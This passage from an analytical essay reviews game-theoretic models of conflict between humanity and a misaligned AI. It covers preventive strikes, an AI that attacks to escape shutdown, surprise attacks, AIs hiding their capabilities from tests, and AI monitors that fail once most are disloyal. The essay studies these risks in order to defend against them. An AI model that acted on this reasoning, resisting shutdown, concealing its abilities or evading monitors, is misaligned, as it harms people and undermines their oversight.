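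A side that expects to become relatively weaker has a reason to fight early. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. In the table, humanity with a thousandfold stake advantage wins 94% of the time if the conflict comes after 24 months, but only 49% if it comes after 40. If people were sure a conflict was coming, they would do better to shut the AI down early. An AI that foresaw this might strike first, even though waiting would otherwise favour it.

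The danger of a preventive war is lower if the AI's growth has a limit. Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in capability, which would also stop the stake advantage from running out.

### When the AI can hardly lose

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that models of strategic conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because a vastly stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

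We can see why by putting more extreme numbers into Salib and Goldstein's example of a war over resources. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 0.1% of all resources, the AI could expect to gain, on average, 99.8% of the total by fighting. To keep the peace, humanity would have to settle for 0.2% or less.

The raffle still works at such large gaps, but it leads to much the same conclusion. If A is a million, v is 1,000 and the AI's stake is 100, the AI spends about 0.1 and wins 99.9% of the time, so humanity's enormous stake cannot deter it.

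We also shouldn't put much trust in the raffle's exact figure of one in a thousand for humanity's chance of winning, because it assumes that even the smallest effort gives a contestant some chance. Humanity's chance would be half as large in the all-pay auction, and in a difference-form contest humanity might not resist at all.

Some models don't include a contest. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a more powerful agent takes what weaker ones own. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), Saklakov assumes that an AI that tries to take over always succeeds, and asks when it would want to try. The AI earns one unit in each period until people shut it down. Attacking reduces its payoff once but removes the risk of shutdown.

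Suppose the AI values each period 1% less than the one before and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period. By Saklakov's formulas, staying peaceful is worth about 50 units and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost of the attack, so the AI attacks if that cost is below about 49. If the chance of shutdown is 5%, the AI attacks if the cost is below about 82.

A higher human stake could therefore both discourage and encourage an attack by the AI. People with more to lose would make an attack harder, but they would also be quicker to shut the AI down, which gives it more reason to attack. The first effect weakens as the AI becomes more able, because people can do less to hinder it. Mohseni similarly argues that if people can destroy 5 units of output, they seriously threaten an AI that produces 100, but pose only a trivial threat to one that produces 100,000.

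### An attack without warning

In a contest, both sides choose their effort, but humanity might not get to choose if the AI attacked before people knew they were in a conflict. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes an agent so far ahead that the rest of humanity "cannot meaningfully contest" its choices. Goldstein adds that AI systems may make decisions within nanoseconds, leaving people little time to react even to an attack they can see.

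After a surprise attack, humanity has only the defences it built beforehand, such as secure computer systems and emergency plans. Suppose these defences amount to 10 units, the AI's stake is 100, and the AI is a thousand times as capable as humanity. By the square-root rule, the AI needs to spend only about 1 unit, and humanity survives 1% of the time. If humanity had time to respond and a stake of 100,000, it would survive half the time. Defences a hundred times as large would raise its chance of surviving a surprise attack to 10%.

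Humanity's stake still has some influence, but only through how much people prepared while the danger was uncertain.

A high human stake also gives the AI more reason to hide its plans. In this example, the AI gains 98 on average from a surprise attack, but only 25 if humanity is ready to fight as hard as its stake justifies. If humanity received a warning half the time, its overall chance of survival would be about one in four, so better detection could help more than being willing to fight even harder.

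A highly capable AI may be difficult to detect, because even one that isn't hostile can have a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding abilities takes little effort and is unlikely to fail, and highly capable systems aren't too common, all such systems pretend to be less capable, whatever their goals. People then can't tell from tests how large A has become, and finding that an AI has hidden its abilities doesn't prove that it is hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against halting AI based on capability alone.

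### Humanity's starting advantages

The case for optimism is strongest early on, when an AI could be much more capable than people but have few resources. Humans own the land, factories, power stations and data centres. Even in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, where power decides everything, the AI has to acquire resources from weaker people before it is strong enough to take them from stronger ones. If people notice and resist at that stage, their higher stake can still make a large difference.

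An AI may also need people to keep its chips, electricity and equipment working. Mohseni works out when this protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them. They can be as well off as they were before AI only if

share of resources people need < share of the AI's output that depends on people + share it would lose in a conflict

Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 8% of its output without their cooperation and another 5% in a conflict, it can do better by leaving people that 10% than by fighting. If automation cut the 8% loss to 1%, the total would fall to 6%, and people would no longer have enough leverage. A higher stake helps only by increasing the damage people are willing and able to do, not by making the AI depend more on their cooperation.

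Not everyone who controls something the AI needs would benefit. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete and give each no more than they would have without a deal. Unless the groups acted together, only those who controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere would benefit.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that people might avoid catastrophe even against an AI they couldn't defeat. If they could move to a rival AI's territory, each AI would have a reason to take less from them. A patient AI with no rivals would leave them enough to keep producing, because it could then take more over time. Even an AI with no long-term interest in people couldn't steal what they hadn't yet made, so they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless it paid them in advance.

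People are worse off in each of these cases than in the one before, and all three require the AI to want something people produce. People's willingness to fight would not help much, because Thompson assumes in the later cases that the AI is too strong for them to punish.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful about resistance. It argues that desperate people can do damage out of proportion to their numbers, so a stronger group often finds it easier to avoid them or share resources than to destroy them. This fits the paradox of power. But in the historical examples people fought other people, so differences in ability were limited, and the essay concedes that weaker groups are sometimes wiped out. It also argues that greater capability makes it easier for an AI to avoid people as well as to destroy them. That is true, but an AI that wanted the land and energy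 people use could not get them by avoiding people.

Friendly AI systems could change the odds much more than human determination. Suppose a hostile AI is a thousand times as able as people, and humanity has friendly systems half as able as that AI. If those systems did the fighting, the capability ratio A would fall from 1,000 to 2. With a tenfold stake advantage, humanity's chance of winning would then rise from 1% to 83%. If the friendly systems also improved as fast as the hostile AI, A would stay at 2 and humanity would keep its advantage.

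But the friendly systems would have to stay loyal. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs to make it harder for them to combine against people. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty as long as the mob can't coordinate. Different designs might stop many weaker AIs from acting together, but they would not protect people from a single very powerful one.

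AI systems could also monitor one another, but Mohseni finds that this works only while enough of them are loyal. Suppose loyal systems leave 20% of resources to people, while disloyal ones keep everything and so tend to spread faster. If all the monitors are loyal, they catch half of the disloyal systems and take away 80% of what those systems have. The average disloyal system then loses 40%, more than the 20% it gains by not sharing, so disloyalty dies out. But if the monitors come from the same population and more than half of it is already disloyal, they catch too few disloyal systems, which then take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.
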